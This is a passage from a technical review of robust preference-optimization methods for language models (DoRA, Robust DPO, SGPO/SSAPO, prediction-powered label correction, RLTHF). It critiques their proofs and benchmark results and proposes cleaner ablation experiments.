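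On ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF, DoRA had no clear advantage over simpler methods. With Mistral-7B, Robust DPO won 77.8% of comparisons, DoRA 75.4%, Dr. DPO 75.2% and DPO 74.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, DoRA led with 75.4%, against 74.2% for Robust DPO. The reported spreads were about 1 to 2 points. Zhu and colleagues' statement that DoRA had the lowest loss rate (the share of comparisons lost) of all the methods is true only for Llama. With Mistral, Robust DPO lost 20.0% and DoRA 21.4%.

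On UltraFeedback, DoRA raised LIRE's length-controlled win rate from 28.7% to 31.3% and left RRHF's almost unchanged, but listwise DPO's fell slightly, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it fell because UltraFeedback's winning responses come from many models. DoRA assumes that the trusted responses have a single source, and a classifier will struggle to recognize a mixture. This explanation is reasonable, but it should apply equally to LIRE and RRHF, whose win rates didn't fall. The half-point drop is also well within the noise for 805 prompts.

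The concern behind the explanation still applies to the running case, where a developer would have only 2,000 winning responses, written by 17 different models, to train the classifier on. The classifier might also just learn to recognize the policy's style and give nearly every pool pair a low weight.

### Matching the objective to the mismatch

Self-annotation creates a further problem for all the methods that rely on the loss. SPA's labels follow the policy's own rankings, so if the reference model stays the same, a wrong label starts training with a positive margin and a low loss, just as a correct one does. Dr. DPO therefore has no basis for giving it less weight. Robust DPO's assumption that errors are random also fails, because the errors follow the policy's biases. DPO-PRO can still reduce the effect of labels the policy was unsure about. These objectives are likely to be more useful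 when a separate judge labels the pool, since its mistakes will often conflict with what the policy has learned from the seed.

In that case, Robust DPO and Dr. DPO are the easiest to try, because each changes only a line or two of the DPO loss. If an audit shows errors spread evenly across topics and lengths, Robust DPO is the better choice. The worst-case methods make more sense for the seed alone, whose labels the developer trusts, than for the pool. Chu and colleagues' SGPO also trains against an adversary, but with a different setup.

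| Objective | Mismatch it addresses | Effect on high-loss pairs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Random wrong labels | Slightly less weight relative to other pairs than in DPO | A good estimate of the flip rate |
| Dr. DPO | A minority of wrong labels, at an unknown rate | Much less weight | A policy that already ranks most pairs correctly |
| KLDPO | A different mix of the prompts, responses or preferences in the training data | Much more weight | Clean labels |
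| WDPO | Data slightly different from any in the training set | No reweighting, but a penalty on sensitivity to small changes | Clean labels and extra computation |
| DPO-PRO | Labels about which the judge is unsure | Depends on how sure the judge was | Well-calibrated soft labels |
| DoRA | Responses from several sources of uneven quality | More weight if the responses resemble trusted ones | Enough trusted responses, ideally from one source |

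## Training against a worst-case shift: SGPO and SSAPO

Chu and colleagues combined self-annotation with a worst-case objective. Their framework, Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), treats preference training as a game against an adversary who can distort the training data. Their algorithm, Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO), applies SGPO to labels that the policy produced itself. In the running case, SSAPO reached much higher win rates than SPA. They also offer a proof that SGPO limits the damage from wrong labels. The win rates are worth taking seriously, but ordinary DPO has the same guarantee, so the proof is not evidence that they came from robust training.

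Chu, Zhang and colleagues posted two versions of *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* in February 2025 and published it in the main conference track of NeurIPS later that year. An August 2026 survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, repeats the claim that SGPO has "regret guarantees under bounded distribution shift".

### The Wasserstein distance

SGPO limits the adversary by Wasserstein distance, as WDPO does. For margins, which are single numbers, the least average distance that the probability has to move is

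W(P, Q) = min E|u − v|,

where u follows P, v follows Q, and the minimum is over every way of matching the two.

If three preference pairs have margins of 2, 0.5 and −1, each with probability 1/3, lowering the last margin to −1.3 moves a third of the probability by 0.3. The new distribution is therefore at a distance of 0.1 from the old one. A KL adversary cannot reach it at any radius, because it can only reweight the existing margins, and none of them is −1.3.

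### The game and the loop

A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, has a leader who moves first and a follower who sees that move before responding. Other researchers have used the same structure with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower. In SGPO the leader is the policy π, and the follower is an adversary who chooses the distribution of margins on which that policy does worst:

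min_π max_{P : W(P, P̂) ≤ ε} E_{ξ∼P}[−log σ(ξ)].

Here P̂ is the distribution of margins in the training data and ε is the radius. Because the adversary moves second, the leader does best by choosing a policy that performs tolerably well whatever the adversary picks.

SSAPO starts, like SPA, with DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs. It then goes through the same three batches of prompts, repeating four steps:

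1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward.
2. The developer computes the margin ξ of every pair under the current policy.
3. A general-purpose optimizer solves for the worst distribution of margins within ε.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, weighted according to that solution.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation, so Chu and colleagues make two approximations. They replace the curve −log σ(ξ) with straight lines that touch it, usually six, and they split the pairs at random into groups of 100 and solve each group separately.

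### Ordinary DPO has the same regret bound

Chu and colleagues claim that SGPO's regret is at most 2Lε on every distribution within ε of the training data. Regret is how much worse a policy does on a distribution than the best policy for that distribution. L is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data moves. For −log σ(ξ) as a function of the margin, L is 1.

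Their definition of regret must be corrected for the claim to be meaningful. It averages the loss over a distribution of margins, but a policy affects the loss only through the margins it produces. Once their distribution is fixed, every policy has the same loss, so regret is always zero. The sensible reading is that P is a distribution over preference pairs, and that each policy gives those pairs its own margins. Let J(π, P) be the average loss of policy π on P, and assume that, for every policy, this loss differs between two distributions by at most L times the distance between them.

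The bound then takes one line. Let π_S be SGPO's policy, P any distribution within ε of the training data, π_P the best policy for P, and let the maximum run over every Q within ε of the training data:

J(π_S, P) ≤ max_Q J(π_S, Q) ≤ max_Q J(π_P, Q) ≤ J(π_P, P) + 2Lε.

The first inequality holds because P is one of the distributions the maximum covers, and the second because π_S is the policy with the smallest worst case. The third holds because any such Q is within ε of the training data, which is within ε of P, so Q and P are at most 2ε apart.

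The same assumption gives the same result for ordinary DPO. Let π_D be the policy that minimizes the average loss on the training data P̂. Then

J(π_D, P) ≤ J(π_D, P̂) + Lε ≤ J(π_P, P̂) + Lε ≤ J(π_P, P) + 2Lε.

Moving from P to P̂ lowers performance by at most Lε, π_D does at least as well as π_P on P̂, and moving back lowers performance by at most another Lε. The repaired bound is correct, but because the proof doesn't use an adversary, it holds for any method that fits its training data well. A developer therefore can't use it to choose SGPO over DPO.

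The bound is also too loose to be much use for self-annotation, although Chu and colleagues present it as formal robustness to annotation noise. Suppose a policy gives every pair a margin of 0.5. Reversing a label turns 0.5 into −0.5, a distance of 1, so a flip rate of 35% puts the correctly labelled data at a distance of 0.35. The regret bound is then 2 × 0.35 = 0.70. A policy identical to the reference model has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 on every pair, and since losses can't be negative, its regret can't exceed 0.69. At this flip rate, the guarantee is therefore weaker than the one you get without training. The radius that worked best in the experiments, 0.01, would cover a flip rate of only 1% in this example.

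### The argument that DPO does worse

Chu and colleagues also try to prove that DPO degrades more than SGPO when the data shifts a long way. The proof uses SGPO's 2Lε bound for a distribution more than ε from the training data, where the bound doesn't apply, so it doesn't show how SGPO performs there or that DPO does worse.

The conclusion is also false in general. In the earlier example, programming questions make up 10% of the seed prompts and 55% of the pool. Suppose people prefer the better response 80% of the time on programming questions and 70% of the time in general chat. If the policy is flexible enough to learn the two topics separately, the best margins are log 4, or about 1.39, for programming and log(7/3), or about 0.85, for chat, whatever the share of programming questions. DPO with enough data learns these margins from the seed and has no regret on the pool, even though 45%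 of the probability has moved.

A large shift hurts DPO only when it changes which policy is best. That can happen because people's preferences differ between the two sets, or because the policy is too limited to do well on both topics. A shift can be large without either being true.

### An adversary who moves margins

If the adversary can move margins without limit, SGPO and DPO would train the same policy, because the worst-case loss is just the ordinary loss plus ε.

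The three margins from before, 2, 0.5 and −1, have losses of 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31, which average 0.638. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move the probability by an average distance of 0.1. It raises the average loss more by splitting off a small part of the probability and moving that part a long way than by lowering the worst margin.

| What the adversary moves | New margin | Rise in the average loss |
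|---|---|---|
| The whole third pair, by 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.076 |
| 1% of the total probability, by 10 | −11 | 0.0969 |
| 0.1% of the total probability, by 100 | −101 | 0.0997 |

The rise approaches 0.1 but can never exceed it. When the margin ξ is very negative, the loss is almost exactly −ξ, so lowering the margin by one adds almost one to the loss, and it never adds more than one at any margin. The starting point hardly matters, since a sliver taken from the pair with a margin of 2 would also bring the rise close to 0.1. The worst case is therefore the ordinary loss plus ε, whatever the three margins are.

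Compare this policy with another one that gives the same pairs different margins:

| Policy | Margins | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.638 | 0.738 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.440 | 0.540 |

Policy B is better by 0.198 under either loss. Adding the same constant to every policy's loss doesn't change how the policies rank, so the policy that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the DPO loss. A larger ε raises the reported loss without changing what the policy learns.

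Chu and colleagues state this identity as a lemma in the latest version of their paper. It is a special case of a theorem by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, whose 2018 article on Wasserstein robustness is the source of most of the mathematical tools in SSAPO. They proved that if the loss is convex (its graph never bends downwards) and the data can lie anywhere, the worst-case average is the ordinary average plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss. For −log σ(ξ), the steepest slope is 1.

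### An adversary who moves responses

The result is different if the adversary alters the responses and leaves the policy to compute the margins. Suppose the margin is linear, ξ = w·v, where v is the difference between the two responses' features and w is what training adjusts. Changing v by a small amount now changes the margin in proportion to the length of w. The same theorem gives a worst-case loss of

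E[−log σ(w·v)] + ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The added term depends on the policy, so it does change which policy is best. Statisticians call this regularization, which means adding a penalty that discourages a model from reacting too strongly to its inputs, and they were using it long before anyone derived it from an adversary.

A one-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose people prefer responses with a certain feature 80% of the time, so v is 1 in 80% of the labelled pairs and −1 in the rest. The training loss is

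0.8 · [−log σ(w)] + 0.2 · [−log σ(−w)] + ε|w|.

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(w) = 0.8 − ε for any ε below 0.3. Ordinary DPO learns the correct 80%, with a margin of 1.39. With ε = 0.1, the policy learns 70%, with a margin of 0.85, and at ε = 0.3 or above it learns no preference. If the adversary moved margins instead, the policy would learn 80% for every ε.

In a language model the margin isn't a linear function of the text, so this exact formula doesn't hold. The worst-case loss is still at most the ordinary loss plus ε times the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the text. WDPO's gradient penalty is an average version of that rate. So a Wasserstein adversary can be useful in preference training if it acts on the text. SSAPO's adversary acts on margins, which takes far less computation but removes the part that would have changed the policy.

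Even the version that moves responses isn't designed to handle wrong labels, because a flipped label changes which response wins without changing either text. The penalty helps with flips only indirectly, by making the policy more conservative about everything it learns.

### What the solver returns

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations move SSAPO away from the exact solution, which they say it would recover with infinitely many lines and a single group. But the exact solution trains the same policy as DPO, so any benefit SSAPO has beyond self-annotation must come from the approximations.

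The optimization problem in step 3 follows another of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's theorems. For each pair i and each straight line k, the solver chooses a share s_ik of the pair's probability and a movement q_ik, to maximize

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k s_ik · ℓ_k(ξ_i − q_ik/s_ik),

where ℓ_k is the k-th line and N is the number of pairs. Two constraints apply. The total movement, (1/N) Σ|q_ik|, can't exceed ε, and the shares of each pair must add up to 1. In effect the adversary may cut a pair's probability into up to K pieces and send each piece to a different margin, but can't take probability from one pair and give it to another.

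The pseudocode then adds up each pair's shares and uses the total as that pair's weight in the DPO update. Since the constraint fixes every total at 1, all pairs get the same weight. As written, step 4 is therefore plain DPO on self-annotated pairs, apart from a penalty that the algorithm lists as optional. Chu and colleagues describe SSAPO as a "distributionally robust reweighting of synthetic annotations", so the code they link to may compute the weights differently. Printing the weights for one batch before using the method would show whether they vary.

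Suppose the code does use the moved margins, for example by computing each pair's update at its moved margin. With ε = 0.01 and groups of 100, the adversary can move the margins in each group by up to 1 in total. If every margin is 0.5 and the adversary spreads the movement evenly, each margin falls to 0.49 and each pair's weight in the update rises from 0.378 to 0.380. If the adversary applies all the movement to one pair, that pair's weight rises to 0.622 and the other 99 stay the same. Either way, the total weight in the group rises by about 0.6%. A change this small seems unlikely to add several points to a win rate unless it builds up over the three rounds.

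The straight lines don't help by themselves. If the steepest of the six has a slope of −0.9, the worst-case loss is the approximate ordinary loss plus 0.9ε, which adds the same constant to every policy's loss. Solving the groups separately adds that constant to each group's loss. The lines also make the worst-case distribution ambiguous. When several margins already lie on the steepest line, moving any of them raises the loss equally, so many distributions are equally bad and the solver's choice among them depends on where it started. Any weights derived from that choice would be partly arbitrary.

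A limit on how far margins can move would make training slightly favour policies with no very low margins. Suppose the adversary can't push a margin below −3. For policy A in the earlier table, the adversary's best move is then to send 5% of the probability from −1 to −3, which raises the loss by 0.087. For policy B, whose lowest margin is 0, the best move raises the loss by only 0.079. Chu and colleagues' appendix suggests they may have such a limit, because they derive the lines for −log x with x between 0 and 1, whereas their loss is −log σ(ξ) for any margin ξ. If x stands for the probability σ(ξ), the adversary has a bounded range and the objective is no longer DPO's. If the lines are applied to margins directly, they are wrong. At a margin of 0.5, −log x is 0.69 but the true loss is 0.47, and the method requires the lines to stay below the loss curve.

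A bounded adversary would still have a drawback in self-annotation. The policy ranked the responses itself, so the pairs with the lowest margins are the ones it was least sure about. SPA trains more gently on such doubtful labels, but an adversary that concentrated on low margins would give them more weight.

### The headline results

Chu and colleagues tested SSAPO on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They used the same split of UltraFeedback as the running case, so the seed labels again come from GPT-4. They copied most of the baseline scores from Kim and colleagues' SPA paper instead of rerunning the baselines. In the table, "Iterative DPO" labels new responses with PairRM or a prompted language model.

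| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO on the seed | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Iterative DPO, PairRM | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| Mistral-7B | Iterative DPO, prompted judge | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Mistral-7B | SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B | SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| Llama3-8B | DPO on the seed | 20.61% | 18.04% | – |
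| Llama3-8B | SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
| Llama3-8B | SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

The gains on AlpacaEval are large for both models, but MT-Bench supports them only for Llama. On Mistral, SSAPO scored lower on MT-Bench than SPA and slightly lower than DPO trained on the seed data alone, although Chu and colleagues write that the MT-Bench scores corroborate the improvement. The gap to DPO, 0.13 points over 80 questions, is probably too small to mean that SSAPO did harm, but a model that had become much better in general should have scored higher.

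Some of the improvement on AlpacaEval comes from longer answers. Compared with DPO on the seed, SSAPO raised Mistral's raw win rate by 28 points and its length-controlled rate by 15. The 15-point gain is still big, if the length correction works well for answers this long.

Chu and colleagues also compare their 7-billion-parameter policy with Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Their table probably swaps Mistral-Large's two rates. It lists 21.4% as the length-controlled rate and 32.7% as the raw rate, while the public AlpacaEval leaderboard lists them the other way round. SSAPO appears to beat Mistral-Large on both rates in the table, but if the leaderboard is right, SSAPO's length-controlled rate of 24.44% is well below Mistral-Large's 32.7%.

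### How much of the gain comes from robustness

The comparison with SPA can't answer this because the two teams' pipelines may differ in many ways. Chu and colleagues' test of different radii is more useful because setting ε = 0 turns their method into self-annotated DPO with no adversary and keeps the rest of the pipeline the same. All of these runs used Mistral-7B.

| Radius ε | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
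|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.76% | 26.58% |
| 0.01 | 24.44% | 35.82% |
| 0.03 | 22.42% | 32.30% |
| 0.05 | 23.20% | 32.92% |
| 0.1 | 19.78% | 25.84% |

SSAPO beats SPA by 9.05 points. Without the adversary, it still leads by 4.37 points, even though SPA also smooths its doubtful labels. Something other than robustness accounts for that part of the lead, perhaps different training settings or a different way of generating responses. The adversary accounts for at most the remaining 4.68 points.

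That figure is probably too high, because Chu and colleagues picked 0.01 as the best of four positive radii using the benchmark itself. The win rates at the four radii average 22.46%, which is 2.7 points above the result at ε = 0. With 805 prompts, the margin of error on a difference between two such win rates is about 4 points if the two scores are independent. The margin is somewhat smaller here because both policies answered the same prompts, but it doesn't include variation between training runs.

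The experiments offer two indications of how large that variation is, and they point in different directions. Changing the seed data made little difference to the length-controlled rate:

| Draw of 2,000 seed pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.43% | 29.10% | 2,648 |
| Second | 23.20% | 32.92% | 3,416 |
| Third | 23.75% | 24.47% | 2,121 |

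The second row matches the result at ε = 0.05, so all three runs probably used that radius. Their scores are within 1.4 points of one another, and each is at least 2.6 points above the single run at ε = 0. This is the best evidence that the adversary helps, but it would be much stronger if Chu and colleagues had also repeated the ε = 0 run with each seed.

The results from varying the number of straight lines are less favorable. Five lines gave a length-controlled win rate of 22.89%, six gave 23.20% and seven gave 19.05%, which is lower than with no adversary. Chu and colleagues suggest that a finer approximation may overcomplicate the optimization. But the sixth and seventh lines barely change the shape of the curve, so a fall of more than 4 points looks more like chance or an unstable solver. If either can lower the win rate that much, a 4.68-point rise isn't strong evidence of a real improvement.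 The raw win rate with seven lines is also identical to the raw rate at ε = 0.1, at 25.84%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Answer length also varied between the seed runs. The second draw's answers were 61% longer than the third's, and its raw win rate was 8 points higher, although its length-controlled rate was slightly lower. Two developers using the same recipe with different seeds could therefore get noticeably different policies. Chu and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to not tuning the radius for each seed. It seems at least as likely that small differences in length after the first round grew over the next two, as happens in other self-annotation loops.

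The results for different group sizes are hard to reconcile with the rest:

| Group size | Solver time on a CPU | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 minutes | 13.70% | 10.00% |
| 200 | 206 minutes | 14.81% | 11.74% |
| 300 | 630 minutes | 16.95% | 14.91% |

With the default group size of 100, SSAPO scored 24.44% in the main experiments but 13.70% here. Chu and colleagues don't explain the difference. These runs may have stopped after fewer rounds, which would also explain why their raw win rates are lower than their length-controlled ones, unlike in all the other SSAPO runs. Chu and colleagues conclude that larger groups improve alignment by allowing finer reweighting. Scores do trend upward with group size, but there was only one run for each size. Tripling the group size also made the solver take 14 times as long.

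Chu and colleagues report scores rising consistently only over the first two of the three rounds. They give no result for Llama at ε = 0, so we can't tell how much of its 11-point lead over SPA comes from the adversary and how much from the rest of the pipeline. The latest version of the paper adds a test with 25% noise, which is closer to the method's stated purpose. But the Mistral baseline in that test differs from the one in the main results, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

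### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The cleanest test would vary only the adversary. The developer would train one policy on the seed, have it write and rank responses to the first 8,000 prompts, and save those pairs. Every version of the method would then train on the saved pairs. If each version generated its own pairs instead, a small difference after one round would change the responses in the next, and by the third round the policies would be learning from different data.

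Four versions would be enough to tell the main explanations apart:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| DPO on the saved pairs (ε = 0) | The gain from self-annotation alone |
| SSAPO with ε = 0.01 | The gain from self-annotation and the adversary together |
| DPO with SSAPO's weights shuffled among the pairs | Whether uneven weights help regardless of which pairs get them |
| DPO with a gradient penalty, as in WDPO | Whether an adversary who moves responses does better |

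If SSAPO's weights all turn out to be 1, the developer can skip the third version, because there is nothing to shuffle.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If the win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, five runs per version give a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the two averages. That would be enough to confirm a gain of 4.7 points but could be too few runs to detect a gain of 2.7. Twenty runs per version would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points. The developer should choose ε on separate prompts before looking at AlpacaEval, and should compare average lengths as well as win rates.

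SGPO's central claim is about wrong labels, so the developer should also vary the share of labels that are wrong. The self-annotated pairs have no gold labels, but UltraFeedback's original response pairs do, so the developer can train on those with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. If the adversary protects against annotation noise, SSAPO's lead over DPO should widen as the flip rate rises. If the lead stays the same, the benefit has some other source, such as a slightly stronger update on every pair, and a developer could probably get it with less compute by raising the learning rate.

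## Spending the human labels that remain

A robust objective can limit the harm from wrong labels, but only people can add information about what people prefer. Once a model labels the pool for almost nothing, the developer's main decision is which pairs people should label. Human labels can correct a bias in the synthetic ones, replace the synthetic labels most likely to be wrong, or serve as examples for the model that labels the rest. The developer must also reserve some of the labelling budget for testing the finished policy.

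### Correcting synthetic labels with an audit sample

A developer can use an audit to measure how far synthetic labels differ from human ones, then subtract the difference. Suppose the model prefers the longer response in 65% of the 58,000 synthetic comparisons. People label 200 of these pairs, drawn at random, and prefer the longer response in 60% of them, while the model preferred it in 66%. The model overstates the share by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 58,000 is 65 − 6 = 59%.

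Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. It works for any average, including a training loss. Write z for a preference pair, y for its human label, ŷ for its synthetic label, N for the size of the pool and n for the number of audited pairs. The corrected loss is

(1/N) Σ_pool ℓ(z, ŷ) + (1/n) Σ_audit [ℓ(z, y) − ℓ(z, ŷ)].

Let A be the pool's average loss under synthetic labels and H its average loss under human labels, which the developer wants to know. The first term is A. If the audited pairs are drawn at random from the pool, the second term is H − A on average, so the sum is H on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if every synthetic label is wrong.

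An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. Suppose a yes/no quantity is "yes" half the time, both for people and for the model, such as whether the first response wins when the order is random. A human label then has a variance of 1/4. The difference between the human and synthetic labels is −1, 0 or 1, and it is non-zero whenever they disagree, so its variance equals the disagreement rate. With a very large synthetic pool, nearly all the uncertainty comes from this difference. At 75% agreement its variance is also 1/4, so the corrected estimate, even with 58,000 synthetic labels, is no more precise than one from the human labels alone.

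Below 75% agreement, the plain correction does worse than ignoring the synthetic labels. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the synthetic loss by a weight λ in both places where it appears. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ it is never less precise than human labels alone. In the yes/no case, the best λ is the correlation between the human and synthetic labels, ρ = 2 × agreement − 1, and each human label then gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone.

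| Agreement with people | Worth of a human label, plain correction | Worth of a human label, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| 95% | 5.00 | 5.26 |

The tuned figure is about 1.5 for a judge like PaLM 2 L, which agreed with people on 78% of summaries, and at most 1.1 for SPA's labels if they are right 60–65% of the time. These gains are much smaller than the Fisher-information figures suggested, where 58,000 labels with a 25% flip rate carried at most as much information as 14,500 clean ones. That calculation assumed random errors at a known rate. The correction assumes nothing about the errors, so the developer has to estimate their effect from the human labels, and the number of human labels limits the precision of that estimate.

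Adding synthetic labels can't remove that limit. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance of any estimate in this unbiased family has a floor proportional to 1/n. With 200 audited pairs and 75% agreement, a pool ten times as large would lower the variance by only about 0.1%.

### Audited pairs from the wrong distribution

The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the audited pairs are representative of the pool. In the earlier example, programming questions made up 10% of the seed and 55% of the pool. Suppose the model overstates people's preference for longer responses by 12 points on programming and 2 points on chat. Its bias over the pool is 0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × 2 = 7.5 points. A developer who measured the bias on the seed would get 0.10 × 12 + 0.90 × 2 = 3 points, so the correction would leave 4.5 points of bias in place.

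If the developer knows each pair's chance of being audited, they can correct the estimate by weighting each audited pair by the inverse of that chance. A developer who audits 1 in 100 programming pairs and 1 in 1,000 chat pairs would count each audited programming pair as 100 pairs and each audited chat pair as 1,000. This makes the estimate unbiased again, provided that every pair had some chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes the sampling scheme doesn't depend on earlier answers. Newer versions allow labelling that adapts to those answers.

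When the probabilities are unknown, the developer can estimate density ratios instead. Statisticians call the resulting estimator doubly robust because only the ratios or the synthetic labels need to be right, not both. If the ratios are right, the correction removes any labeller's bias. If the synthetic labels match people's preferences on average for every kind of pair, there is no bias to remove, and wrong ratios don't introduce any.

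In the running case, the seed's responses came from other models and reliable density ratios aren't available for them, so the seed is a poor source of corrections for SPA's labels. The developer needs fresh human labels on pairs that the policy wrote, including some from every round, because the policy writes new responses each time.

### Training on the corrected loss

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called debiased DPO, which applies the plain correction to DPO and uses density ratios to account for human labels collected on other responses. The paper's bound on the policy's shortfall has one term that shrinks with the number of synthetic labels, one that depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, and one for errors in the density ratios. The second term follows the same pattern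 as the yes/no calculation.

Xia and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels, and the researchers made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of them at random. They then restored the original labels on a random 20% of the pairs. A sentiment classifier scored the trained model's reviews higher than the starting model's in 83.9% of cases for DPO on the mixed labels, 93.3% for debiased DPO and 96.1% for DPO on all the original labels.

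The comparison omits the most relevant baseline, DPO on the restored 20% alone. At 60% agreement, the plain correction should make each trusted label less useful than it would be without any synthetic labels, so the 9-point gain over the mixture may come simply from giving the trusted labels more weight. Random flips are also an odd test of a method designed for systematic bias, since Robust DPO already handles them if the flip rate is known.

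*DeDPO* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to image-generating models and reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone. A good synthetic labeller could plausibly explain matching them, but exceeding them needs another explanation, because the correction estimates the same loss that full human labelling would measure directly.

A difficulty arises when a large network trains on the corrected loss. If the human and synthetic labels agree on an audited pair, the pair's contribution to the correction is zero. If they disagree, its contribution is

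−log σ(−ξ) + log σ(ξ) = ξ,

where ξ is the margin under the synthetic label. With 200 audited pairs and 75% agreement, the entire correction rests on 50 pairs, each with 290 times the weight of a pool pair. Pushing ξ down on those 50 pairs lowers the corrected loss without limit. A network that can memorize them has no need to learn what the model's mistakes have in common. The estimate is unbiased for a policy chosen in advance, but training selects the policy using the very labels that are supposed to correct it.

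Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Their update is in effect a weighted average of two gradients, the tuned correction with weight a and the uncorrected synthetic gradient with weight 1 − a. If B is the bias of the synthetic gradient and V the variance of the corrected one, the best weight for a very large pool is

a = B² / (B² + V).

For the yes/no quantity, with 200 human labels and 75% agreement, the tuned correction has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the synthetic labels are biased by 3 points, the best a is 0.49 and the typical error falls to 2.1 points. If they are biased by 10 points, the best a is 0.91 and the error is 2.9 points, so the synthetic labels hardly help. But the developer must estimate the bias from the same 200 labels, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and so can't distinguish a bias of 3 points from none.

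Frankel and colleagues adjust the weights automatically during training. They report better results than the unbiased methods in experiments, the largest of which fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback. Their theory assumes a fresh random batch of human labels at every step, but a developer with a few hundred labels will reuse each one many times, so the model may still memorize them. With so few labels, the correction is safer for evaluating a finished policy than for training one.

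### Sending people the pairs that a model probably got wrong

A random audit spends most of its labels on pairs that the model labelled correctly. Routing instead means choosing the pairs on which a human label is most likely to change something. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed such a system at Microsoft. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the process has four steps:

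1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The developer sorts the same pairs by the margin that the reward model gives the labelled winner. A high margin means that the label fits the general pattern, and a negative one means that it conflicts with it.
3. The developer flips the labels with the most strongly negative margins automatically. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking, where the margins are low but less extreme.
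4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times for emphasis, and on the high-margin synthetic labels. The process then starts again with a new ranking.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran this loop on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the full dataset. They tested it on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of forum-post summaries, using each dataset's existing labels in place of new annotators. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test labels rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs helped far less, raising accuracy on HH-RLHF by about 1 point.

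The HH-RLHF figure is surprisingly high, given that the reward models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* matched held-out crowdworker labels only 72–76% of the time. The test labels in the RLTHF experiment were probably cleaner or more predictable than the original ones, in which case a developer with ordinary annotators should expect smaller savings.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from routing. Relabelling 6% of the pairs can correct at most 6% of the labels, so most of the 15-point improvement must come from what the reward model generalizes from them. An ablation removed parts of the method and measured accuracy after five rounds:

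| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful synthetic ones | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels alone barely helped. The larger improvement came from repeating them and removing doubtful synthetic labels, but the random-selection baseline included neither step. A fair test of routing would add both steps to the baseline.

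RLTHF's labels improved policies trained with DPO. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the policy trained on RLTHF's labels for HH-RLHF beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons. The figures were 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels, 52.5% with random human labels added and 55.7% for the full set of human labels. On TL;DR, all four policies scored between 59.2% and 62.3% and ranked in the same order. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues think RLTHF beat full human labelling because it filters out annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but a model's verdicts can't show whether people would agree.

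Routing misses systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference and gives those labels high margins, so routing never sends them to a person. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ask people to check a small sample of high-margin pairs, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 58 pairs in a pool of 58,000. The problem is worse with SPA, because no label conflicts with the policy's own ranking. A developer could instead send people the pairs on which SPA and the linear probe disagree, since the two methods will make some different mistakes.

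Routed labels can't serve as an audit either. If people reject 50% of the routed labels, the flip rate for the whole pool could still be 20%.

### Choosing which responses to compare

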